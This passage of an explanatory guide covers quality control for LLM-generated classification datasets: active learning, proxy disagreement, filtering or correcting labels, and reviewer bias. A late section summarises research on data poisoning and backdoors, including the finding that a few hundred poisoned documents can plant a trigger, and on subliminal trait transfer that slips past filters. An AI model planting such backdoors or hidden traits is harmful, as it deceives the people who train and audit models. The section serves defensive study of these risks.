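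Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured the effect on purpose-built samples. Their classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of comments. The first sample had 50 examples, all of them aimed at Muslims, along with 50 other comments. Nine methods then each chose 1,000 more comments to label, 100 at a time, and the researchers ran every method 25 times. This table shows four of them:

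| How the next comments were chosen | Hate speech against Muslims found | Hate speech against other religions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier least sure | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| BADGE (unsure and varied) | 22% | 10% | 0.12 |
| DAL (least like the labelled comments) | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of target comments found with the share of flags that were correct. A variant of DAL had the highest F1, at 0.18. Neither BADGE nor DAL was significantly worse, although DAL found more than five times as much of the hate speech left out of the first sample as BADGE did. A builder who looks only at the overall F1 could miss such a gap.

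The biased first sample explains only part of the 2%, because choosing the least certain comments still found only 5% of the hate speech when the first sample covered all the religions. The method did poorly on a rare and difficult class with either first sample. The effect of the biased first sample is clearer with random choice, which found 49% of the hate speech against Muslims but only 17% of the rest, even after 1,000 more labels.

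The bias hardly mattered on news articles. The first sample left out sports, but every method except random choice still found 86% to 91% of the sports articles, while random choice found 56%. Sports articles are easy to recognise, so a classifier soon learns to identify them once a few have labels. The danger is therefore greatest for rare texts that are hard to distinguish from similar texts, and many label errors in generated text are like this.

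Discriminative active learning (DAL) trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones and picks the texts that look least like the labelled set. A builder could try a simple version with the embeddings and linear classifiers that the proxies already use. But looking for unusual texts doesn't always work. Core-Set, which picks the texts farthest from any labelled one, found only 16% of the missing hate speech.

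Adding random texts to each batch is a simpler safeguard, and it probably lowers the score only a little. On Ahmadnia and colleagues' five tasks, reading the least certain text in each cluster gave an average score of 69.0% at 100 labels, compared with 67.7% for random choice. Choosing every text this way gained only about a point, so choosing half at random shouldn't lose much more than half of that.

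### Comparing proxies and deciding when to stop

A builder with only one sample can still estimate how much the proxies' labels depend on which texts it happened to include. The builder splits the sample randomly into halves, trains a set of proxies on each half, and compares the labels the two sets give to the unread texts. Where the two sets disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 14% of the texts, for example, it is at least 7%. Proxies trained on the whole sample should do somewhat better. Repeating the split several times also shows which texts keep changing class, and those are good ones to read next.

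This test can't find a kind of text that is missing from the whole sample, because both sets of proxies may make the same mistake. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, partly addresses this by approximating the share of the dataset with mistakes of kinds that nobody has seen yet. The reviewer notes the kind of every mistake in a random sample, counts the kinds that appeared exactly once, and divides that count by the sample size. With four such kinds in 200 texts, the estimate is 2%, or about 112 of 5,600 texts.

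A sensible rule is to read in batches and stop when a new batch barely reduces the disagreement and the Good–Turing estimate is low enough for the builder's purpose. Stable labels alone aren't a good reason to stop if the proxies chose most of the texts, because the labels also stay stable when the chosen texts don't include the proxies' mistakes.

### A plan for six classes

Suppose a builder has 5,600 generated tweets, with about 933 for each of six emotions. The plan below involves reading about 330 of them, which would take a little over two and a half hours at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators:

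| Step | Tweets to read | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 30 at random from each emotion's prompt |
| 2 | About 30 | One at random from each cluster that step 1 missed |
| 3 | 60 | Tweets likely to belong to the rarest classes |
| 4 | 60 | 30 at random, and 30 on which proxies trained on different halves disagree |

For step 2, the builder groups the whole dataset into 120 clusters, averaging 47 tweets each. If the clusters were equal in size, a random sample of 180 tweets would contain none from about 27 of them. An unusual kind of tweet that makes up 1% of the dataset would have 56 examples, enough to form their own cluster if they are similar.

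Suppose step 1 turns up 48 tweets expressing joy, 41 sadness, 33 anger, 27 fear, 14 surprise and 11 love, and the other six are out of scope. Nine of the 11 love tweets came from the 30 "love" prompts. To find 19 more, someone would have to read about 310 tweets chosen at random, but only about 63 from "love" prompts, because 30% of those express love.

Reading the tweets with the highest proxy confidence for love might be even faster, but it would mostly find tweets similar to the 11 the builder already has. So in step 3, the builder can read 30 tweets for love and 30 for surprise, choosing half of each set at random from the tweets generated by that emotion's prompts and half by proxy confidence. If half of the high-confidence tweets express the intended emotion, the builder would then have about 23 examples of love. The builder would also have about 28 examples of surprise if 40% of the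 randomly chosen tweets from surprise prompts express surprise.

The tweets from steps 2 and 3 and the disagreements from step 4 can help train the proxies, but they aren't a representative sample of the dataset. The builder should use only the 210 random tweets to choose w or estimate how often the generator was wrong, scoring each tweet with proxies that weren't trained on it. The audit sample has to be separate from all 330 tweets.

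After step 4, the builder retrains the proxies on new halves. If disagreement has fallen from 14% to 9%, another 60 tweets are probably worth reading. If it has only fallen to 13%, reading more tweets in the same way won't help much, and the builder should try better embeddings or have an LLM check the classes that the proxies still confuse.

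## Correcting labels or discarding texts

In the plan for six emotions, six of the first 180 tweets were out of scope, so the builder can only remove them or reduce their influence on training. When a text has the wrong label, the builder can also correct it, but the checker may pick the wrong class or reject a label that was right. Removing a good text by mistake loses one example, while changing a correct label adds a wrong label to the training data. This favours removal, unless the texts that a filter removes are more useful for training than average.

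### Filtering out-of-scope texts

Chung and colleagues tested removal alongside label replacement. For each of their eight tasks, one of them read 360 generated texts and marked those that were out of scope. Four tasks had at least five such texts, and for these they trained a filter of the same kind as their other proxies. They trained it on 80% of the 360 texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten different splits. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a filter that never removes anything:

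| Task | Out of scope, of 360 | Share | Filter's accuracy | Accuracy of removing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tweets | 74 | 20.56% | 94.9% | 79.4% |
| Sentiment | 13 | 3.61% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Subjectivity | 11 | 3.06% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Clickbait | 5 | 1.39% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Medical sentences | 4 | 1.11% | – | – |
| Formality | 2 | 0.56% | – | – |
| Chatbot requests | 1 | 0.28% | – | – |
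| Grammaticality | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The filters' accuracies look high mainly because out-of-scope texts are rare. The filter was clearly better than removing nothing only on tweets. The clickbait data had only five out-of-scope headlines, one in each test set, so the 100% accuracy there is weak evidence that the filter can catch them.

Chung and colleagues then ran the filters on the full datasets. Label accuracy and similarity to real texts rose slightly or stayed the same, while diversity fell slightly or stayed the same. Model accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. They also compared datasets of equal size, to allow for the texts lost to filtering, and again found no consistent gain.

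They suggest that the filters may have removed useful texts near the boundary between classes. They didn't test this or try removing every out-of-scope text by hand, so a better filter might still have helped. There are also simpler explanations. Removing 1% to 4% of a dataset may be too small a change to notice, since Khan and Misri saw no detectable effect from 10% random label errors. A headline that reads "Valid News" is also unlike any real headline, so what the task model learns from it may seldom affect its answers. These explanations fit the tweets less well, because a fifth of the tweets were out of scope.

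### When discarding is enough in theory

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, are more optimistic about removal. They worked out when training succeeds if an imperfect checker discards every text whose label it rejects. Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong, and the checker keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The texts it keeps with correct labels then make up (1 − p)φ of the original dataset, and those with wrong labels make up pψ. Training succeeds if the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, which means that

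$$p < \frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}$$

Below this threshold, a task model with unlimited data matches the best possible classifier, but above it the model learns the opposite of the true classes.

If 30% of the labels in a dataset of 5,600 texts are wrong, a checker that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones will keep 3,528 correct labels and 504 wrong ones. This leaves 12.5% of the remaining labels wrong. Training should succeed, because the original error rate of 30% is below the threshold of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

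However, if a builder removes nothing, φ and ψ both equal 1 and the threshold is 50%. With 30% of the labels wrong, the theory therefore predicts a perfect task model even without a checker. This checker would change the predicted outcome only if between 50% and 75% of the labels were wrong. At lower error rates, it can help only because real datasets are limited.

The theorem also assumes that the two classes are equally common, and that errors and the checker's decisions are independent from one text to the next. Generated text often breaks these assumptions because its mistakes repeat. If the checker accepts most of a mislabelled batch, most accepted texts of that kind will have wrong labels, even if wrong labels are rare overall. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that treating generated data as real data with noisy labels ignores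 how the content and the label depend on each other. The sudden switch from perfect to useless also results from the idealised limit. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analysed a mix of real and filtered synthetic data and found a smooth transition as label errors increased.

Filtering can still make a large difference, as Feng and colleagues found. They trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, a standard calculation on matrices, and then trained a new model on its answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered answers, the new model was worse than the first. Keeping only the accurate answers nearly doubled the new model's accuracy.

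In another test, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 generate news summaries and kept the ones that were most predictable to a checker model. Llama-3 was better at summarising, but using it as the checker worked about as well as choosing summaries at random. When Llama-2 itself was the checker, training on the chosen summaries produced a better model than the original generator. The threshold φ/(φ + ψ), calculated for each checker, predicted this ranking before any training.

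A builder can estimate φ and ψ from the human-labelled sample, but the estimate of ψ will be imprecise. In a sample of 180 labels, a 10% error rate means only 18 are wrong. If a checker accepts five of those, the estimate of ψ is 28%, but the true value could be from about 10% to 53%.

### Correcting and discarding with the same checker

Rejecting a label identifies the correct one when there are only two classes, but with more classes the checker also has to choose the right replacement. In Li and colleagues' tests on images, their error detector proposed the right replacement for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, with a range of 39% to 93%.

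The next table applies the checker from the example above to two datasets of 5,600 texts. It shows how many labels are wrong after each treatment of the rejected texts:

| Treatment of rejected texts | 30% wrong at first | 3% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 1,680 of 5,600 (30%) | 168 of 5,600 (3%) |
| Discard them | 504 of 4,032 (12.5%) | 50 of 4,939 (1.0%) |
| Correct them, two classes | 896 of 5,600 (16.0%) | 594 of 5,600 (10.6%) |
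| Correct them, 73% of replacements right | 1,214 of 5,600 (21.7%) | 625 of 5,600 (11.2%) |

Discarding the texts a checker rejects reduces the share of wrong labels whenever the checker is more likely to keep a correct label than a wrong one, even if few labels were wrong at the start. Correcting labels with the same checker can increase that share. In the 3% dataset, this checker rejects 543 correct labels and 118 wrong ones, so changing all the rejected labels more than triples the error rate. A builder would normally require more confidence than this checker has before changing a label, and the weight w in Chung and colleagues' formula adds such a requirement.

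The choice between correcting and discarding is less clear at a 30% error rate. With two classes, correcting leaves a slightly higher share of wrong labels than discarding, but it yields 4,704 correctly labelled texts instead of 3,528. Whether the extra correct texts justify the extra errors depends on how much variety those texts add.

### Tests on existing training data

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, compared removal and correction directly. They trained search models on questions, each with at least one passage that answers it and others labelled as irrelevant. Some of the "irrelevant" passages did answer the question. GPT-4o-mini looked for these, and GPT-4o checked its findings. The table gives the average ranking quality of one model on a scale from 0 to 1:

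| Treatment | All 16 test collections | Seven unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Remove the question and all its passages | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Remove only the mislabelled passages | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel the passages as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Removing whole questions discarded more than half the examples in the largest training collection, which may be why it didn't help. Correction also worked better than removal for a larger model. Relabelling the passages raised its average score from 0.504 to 0.518, while removing them lowered it to 0.502. These passages had only two possible labels, so the checker didn't have to choose among several replacements. The relabelled passages were also valuable in themselves, because most questions had only one or two known answers.

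Removal can work very well when errors are common and the detector is precise. Li and colleagues retrained image classifiers without the examples their method flagged. They tested 22 settings, in which between about 5% and 60% of the labels were wrong. Test accuracy rose in all of them, by an average of 11.6 points. Removing an equal number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. On correctly labelled images, the method removed at most 1.2% of the data and accuracy hardly changed.

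Correcting labels or discarding texts achieves little when there are few errors to fix. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 apps as suspected label errors, less than 1%. Neither removing those apps nor switching their labels improved the model. The test data had the same kinds of error as the training data, so the scores may also have understated any benefit.

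### Useful texts that a filter removes

Chung and colleagues' guess about borderline texts would explain why removing a few texts might do disproportionate harm. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) studied mathematically which examples are worth keeping. They call an example hard if it lies near the boundary between classes and easy if it lies far from it. They found that when a builder with plenty of data and an excellent checker must discard a fixed share of the data, it is best to keep hard examples if the generator's labels are excellent and easy ones if its labels are poor. In their simulations, keeping a small set of hard examples beat keeping everything only when data was abundant and the generator was strong.

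Which examples to keep also depends on the amount of data. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping hard examples is close to the best strategy when there are many examples relative to the number of features, and that keeping easy ones is best when there are few.

This theory only partly supports Chung and colleagues' guess. GPT-3 mislabelled many texts on most of their tasks, and when labels are that poor, losing borderline texts should matter less. The guess is more plausible for sentiment and clickbait, where most labels were right. It may also be more relevant now, because current LLMs make fewer mistakes, so a filter that rejects unusual texts is more likely to reject good ones.

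*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) provides some direct evidence that wrongly removing texts does harm. In its tests, a classifier that identifies what a user wants lost accuracy faster when the researchers removed correct examples than when they let wrong ones in, probably because small classes soon had too few examples left.

Weaker checkers also tend to intervene more. In *ARHN* (2026), a project that cleaned training data for search models, Qwen3-8B relabelled an average of 3.1 passages per question and removed 3.9, while the larger Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. Training data refined by the smaller models could be worse, which suggests that many of their extra changes were mistakes. A builder comparing two checkers therefore has reason to be suspicious of the one that rejects more, unless human labels show that it is right.

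### Repeated rounds with a biased checker

A filter's bias can build up if the builder uses accepted texts to produce the next batch. Yi and colleagues studied this process in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In each round, the current model generates data, a checker accepts the items that are close enough to its own estimate of the right answer, and a new model is trained only on those items. Yi and colleagues call this estimate the checker's knowledge center.

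In the first round, filtering can improve the model even if the checker is slightly biased, because it removes random errors. Over many rounds, the model moves towards the checker's knowledge center. If θ<sub>k</sub> stands for the model's weights after k rounds and θ<sub>c</sub> for the knowledge center, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

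where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, only about 1.5% of the initial squared distance remains after 20 rounds, apart from the noise, which disappears if the number of accepted items keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends. The model therefore reaches the truth only if the checker is unbiased. With a mild bias, early gains level off or reverse, and with a strong one the model can end up worse than it started.

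Yi and colleagues also saw early gains and then a plateau when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a checker trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of the images. The final generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. The images got much worse without a checker, and progress stopped early or reversed with weaker ones.

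A builder who generates one dataset and trains one task model goes through only one round. There are more rounds if accepted texts are used as examples in later prompts or to train the next generator. If the checker wrongly rejects mildly teasing headlines as clickbait, for instance, each batch will contain fewer of them, and the mistake will become harder to notice because the checker has fewer to reject. A person could find out what is disappearing by reading a random sample of the rejected texts in each round.

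### Filters based on real examples

Builders who have some labelled real texts can compare the generated ones with them. Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, started with 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class and had Gemini 3 Flash write three times as many texts as they needed. They kept the generated texts whose embeddings were closest to real examples of the requested class, and trained simple classifiers on these and the real examples together.

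The main comparison was with SMOTE, an older method that creates artificial examples by blending the embeddings of real ones. Training with the filtered texts, and giving more weight to those closest to real examples, raised F1 by an average of 2.61 points over SMOTE. But SMOTE did slightly worse than training on the real examples alone, so the gain over that baseline was about 2.0 points. The advantage over SMOTE shrank from 4.89 points with 10 real examples per class to 0.76 with 50.

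Much of the gain came simply from adding generated texts. In a separate test, keeping the best half of the candidates beat SMOTE by 2.74 points, while using all of them beat it by 2.22, so filtering added only about half a point. Weighting texts by distance was 0.22 points better than keeping or discarding them, a difference that could be due to chance. The method also failed with many classes, scoring 0.99 points below SMOTE on a dataset with 77 classes.

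Schindler and Ruz's simplest filter, which used only distance, worked best. A stricter filter that required texts to pass two tests rejected every candidate in six of nine settings on a name-tagging task. Even the simple filter favours typical texts, and like clustering, it may fail to distinguish opposite sentiments about the same film.

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, judge generated examples by their likely effect on training instead. Their method, FROST, uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. It scores each generated example by

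$$u = \hat{R}\cdot g$$

where g is the example's gradient and R̂ is a running average of the gradients of real examples. If u is positive, a small training step on the generated example should also reduce the model's error on real ones. FROST first averages the scores of a whole batch. It keeps the batch if the average is moderate compared with recent batches, and otherwise removes only the examples with unusual scores.

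Wu and colleagues tested FROST on images, on turning questions into database queries, and on predicting purchases and other responses to advertisements:

| Task | Generated data removed | Result with all generated data | Result with FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, three generators | 25–26% | 79.3–80.3% accuracy | 80.0–80.9% accuracy |
| Database queries | 20.4% | 64.8% accuracy | 65.7% accuracy |
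| Advertisements | 36% | Error 0.211% higher than with real data only | Error 0.096% lower than with real data only |

The gains are modest, and on the database task the 0.9 points amount to about nine of 1,034 questions. The advertising result is more striking because unfiltered synthetic data hurt performance. Two variants of FROST that removed more data than the full method did worse than it. One discarded whole batches with unusual scores, which removed 70% of the data and left the error 0.074% higher than with real data only. The other filtered every batch example by example and removed 54%.

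In a short test on images, training on batches with high scores led to faster early progress, but after 30 steps the model was 57.2% accurate, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores. Choosing only the examples that would most help the model at one moment may leave out others that would help it soon afterwards.

### Choosing a treatment

The test on the human-labelled sample that helps the builder choose w can also help them decide whether to correct labels or discard texts. In the earlier example with w at 0.3, about 77% of the proxies' changes were right. At that rate, correcting labels is reasonable if the dataset has many errors and the texts add variety. If fewer than half the changes are right, it is better to discard the texts or keep their original labels.

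Correction is most useful for texts that are hard to replace, such as the few surprising tweets that an LLM wrote when the prompt asked for fear. It's less useful for near-copies. In the earlier example, the builder could correct 50 of the 800 "objective" sentences with the same opening and discard the rest, and the task model would still learn what the opening indicates.

Discarding a text is better than correcting its label when the checker can tell that the label is wrong but not which class is right, or when the labels are already accurate and the builder has texts to spare. The builder can replace discarded texts cheaply, preferably using a different prompt, because the old one would produce the same mistakes. The replacements should go to the classes that lost the most texts.

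Out-of-scope texts are worth removing when they form a large group, such as the hundreds of tweets beginning "No matter what". Scattered ones probably do too little harm to justify a filter that also removes good texts. If the classifier will receive out-of-scope texts in use, the builder could keep some as an "other" class, but there shouldn't be too many. In the tests on classifying what users want, adding more "unknown" examples eventually made the classifier label everything "unknown".

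Down-weighting suits a checker that is informative but often wrong, like the weak model that Kuo and colleagues used for irony. But the checker's scores must reflect how likely each example is to be correct, and examples with a repeated error that the checker confidently accepts will keep their full weight.

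## What partial review cannot see

Correcting, discarding and down-weighting all depend on a person or a checker noticing that something is wrong with a text. One reason to trust a dataset whose labels are good on average is that a classifier learns from the bulk of its texts, so a few random errors do little harm. But such a dataset can still have serious faults that are too rare to affect the average or don't appear in the labels at all.

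### Rare harmful texts

Suppose 10 of 5,600 generated texts are harmful, because they contain a real person's phone number or dangerous medical advice. The chance that a random sample of 270, the largest that Chung and colleagues tested, contains none of the ten is

$$\frac{\binom{5590}{270}}{\binom{5600}{270}} \approx 0.61$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, a reviewer would need to read about 1,450 texts, which would take almost 12 hours at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators.

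Finding one harmful text would hardly help the proxies, because there is no "harmful" proxy unless the reviewer adds that class, and one example is too few to train it. A harmful text may also have the right label. A glowing film review that includes a stranger's phone number is still positive, so a proxy will confirm its label, as will an LLM that checks only the class. An audit will also count the label as correct, so a bound on the average error doesn't cover this kind of harm.

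A targeted search closes this gap, but only for dangers that the builder thinks to look for. A simple pattern search can find phone numbers, and an LLM can check all 5,600 texts for medical advice at roughly the cost of a label check, $1 to $25. If the LLM flagged nine of the ten harmful texts and 2% of the harmless ones, a person would have about 121 texts to read, or an hour's work. The builder can test the search by planting known examples, as Aperstein and Apartsin did with label errors.

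### A few poisoned documents

An attacker can also add harmful texts to the training data to plant a behaviour in the model. This is called data poisoning, and the behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned existing LLMs on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

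This is a problem for any safeguard that limits the share of bad texts. If 250 of 5,600 texts were poisoned, a random sample of 270 would contain about 12 of them. If 250 of 100,000 were poisoned, a sample of the same size would miss all of them about half the time, but the attack might work just as well.

The figure of 250 may not apply to a small classifier, because Souly and colleagues studied models that write text. Other behaviours may also take more or fewer examples. An attacker also needs a way to tamper with the data. Attackers have few ways to do this when builders generate their own texts with a well-known LLM, but more when builders download a synthetic dataset or paste web pages into their prompts.

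Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted behaviour survived clean training in small models. Those models had earlier scored within a point of an unpoisoned model on benchmarks, so good test scores are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

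### Traits that no single text shows

Some properties of a dataset would escape a person who read every text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct an LLM, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They have it continue lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
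4. They fine-tune a student, usually a copy of the same LLM without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in the original 2025 study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teacher models with harmful tendencies passed those on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

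Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary text. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. One LLM discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second LLM rechecked accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%. Students trained on these paraphrases showed a preference for dolphins 19 points higher, and for eagles 11 points higher, than students of a teacher given no such instruction. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. Even paraphrases of sentences attacking dolphins raised students' preference for dolphins by 18 points.

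The signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each item. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a set of lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number overall. In small Pythia models, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, even though no individual list contained anything for a reviewer to object to. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

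Early results suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more than every control did, which chance would seldom raise above about 4%. It also shows the median increase, among those students, in the probability of naming the animal:

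| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. Before training, one student named wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it named them in 50% when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left the instructions out. Tang and colleagues have since produced the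 effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential, but the effect is still fragile.

For most classification datasets, subliminal learning is probably a minor risk. A BERT classifier trained on GPT-written headlines has a different base model from the generator, and it can only choose among a few classes, so it can't express an unrelated preference such as a fondness for owls. The risk is greater when a builder fine-tunes the same open model that wrote the texts and then uses it to generate text. Builders can largely avoid this risk by choosing a task model from a different family.

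A more ordinary skew seems more likely. If an LLM gives women's names to most of the angry customers it invents, the classifier may learn to treat a woman's name as a sign of anger, even if every complaint is realistic and correctly labelled. A builder could discover this by counting names across the dataset, but not by judging one complaint at a time.

Filtering the texts doesn't reliably remove a subliminal trait, but Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where the data came from and testing the generating model may still work. A useful record lists the model, the prompt and any outside material behind each text. The record doesn't detect faults itself, but the builder can use it to identify which generator to test and which texts to remove if a source turns out to be bad, so it also helps with poisoning.

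Testing the generator requires some idea of what to test for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) search for an unknown trait by fine-tuning copies of one base model on several different datasets from the same teacher and comparing how the weights change. A trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas the changes needed for a particular task vary between datasets. Exaggerating the shared change makes the trait visible in the model's answers. The method recovered animal preferences without needing them specified in advance, but it requires several varied datasets, which few people building a single classification dataset have.

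### Mistakes that come from the reviewer

Reading a text doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the same person can label the same text differently on a second reading. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators judge whether sentences from research papers were annoying, and 80 of the sentences came up twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67. Few classification tasks are that subjective, but telling a teasing headline from clickbait may come close.

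People also tire as they label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators worked through seven batches of texts and increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. For two of them, this repetition was most marked in the batches where agreement fell fastest. Long runs of one label can occur by chance, but together with falling agreement they suggest less careful reading.

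A reviewer who sees the generation-time label may also lean towards it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people first reviewed 40 Polish texts that an LLM had labelled for 24 emotions and other qualities, with the labels showing. They agreed with each other and with the LLM 70% to 80% of the time. Without the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. With only two people and a few dozen texts, this is weak evidence that showing labels is harmless. Agreement is also a poor test, because two people who both follow the LLM will agree with each other.

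In a much larger experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that seeing GPT-4's labels strongly influenced which labels people chose. In the study, 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations, with five people reading each excerpt. Without seeing GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five chose 40% of them. When they could see the labels, the figure was 81% to 87%. All five chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time unaided and 38% of the time when the screen highlighted it in advance. Seeing the labels didn't save time, although those participants also had to rate the suggestions.

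When people see an LLM's labels before choosing their own, some of the extra agreement may be an improvement, since the LLM can point out a label they overlooked. But a builder who tests an LLM checker against their labels will overrate it. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against those of people who had seen them, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

People also miss errors in more factual work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposedly AI-generated emissions figures against tables in company reports. They caught 82% of the figures with typos such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those wrong under the task's rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made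 without one.

A reviewer who caught 31% of the wrong labels in a sample of 180 with 18 errors would correct about six and approve the other 12. The builder would then put the generator's error rate at about 3% when it was 10%, and the proxies would learn the 12 mistakes as correct answers. The simulated reviewer in Chung and colleagues' experiment judged the text alone, so their results don't include it. Builders can avoid much of this effect by hiding the generation-time label. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's answer only after giving their own. Even if this makes labelling 50% slower, it adds less than an hour to a sample of 180.

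Proxies can spread a reviewer's consistent mistake through the whole dataset. Suppose a tenth of 5,600 headlines are questions such as "Is Coffee Good for You?", which the builder's definition counts as clickbait, but a hired reviewer always labels them valid news. The sample of 180 contains about 18 of these headlines, all mislabelled, so the proxies learn to label questions as valid news and may relabel most of the 560 in the dataset. If the same reviewer audited the result, they would not notice the error.

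A second reviewer closes this gap if the two work separately. They would disagree on most of the 18 questions, and the builder could then clarify the rule before training the proxies. Both reviewers need to read only 60 of the texts, which would include about six questions. The safeguard fails if both see the same suggested label or misread the rule in the same way.

### Testing the finished model

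A behavioural test gives the task model inputs for which the builder knows what should happen. The builder could take 200 complaints, swap the women's names for men's, and count how many predictions change. If 30 do, the model has probably learned something from the names, even if every training label was right. Other tests can use question headlines or sentences with a negation, such as "not a dull moment".

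These tests detect skewed data and consistent labelling mistakes by their effect on the model, so nobody has to find the texts responsible. They can also reveal a class on which the model performs poorly even when its average accuracy is good. Chung and colleagues note that generated text can be used to test models as well as train them, but someone other than the original reviewer should decide the right answers, or the test will repeat the reviewer's mistakes. Real texts also help, because the generator may leave the same kinds of text out of both the training data and the tests.

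Behavioural tests are much weaker against backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. They also can't show that a dataset is safe to publish. A phone number in one of 5,600 texts may have no effect on the classifier, but anyone who downloads the dataset can read it.
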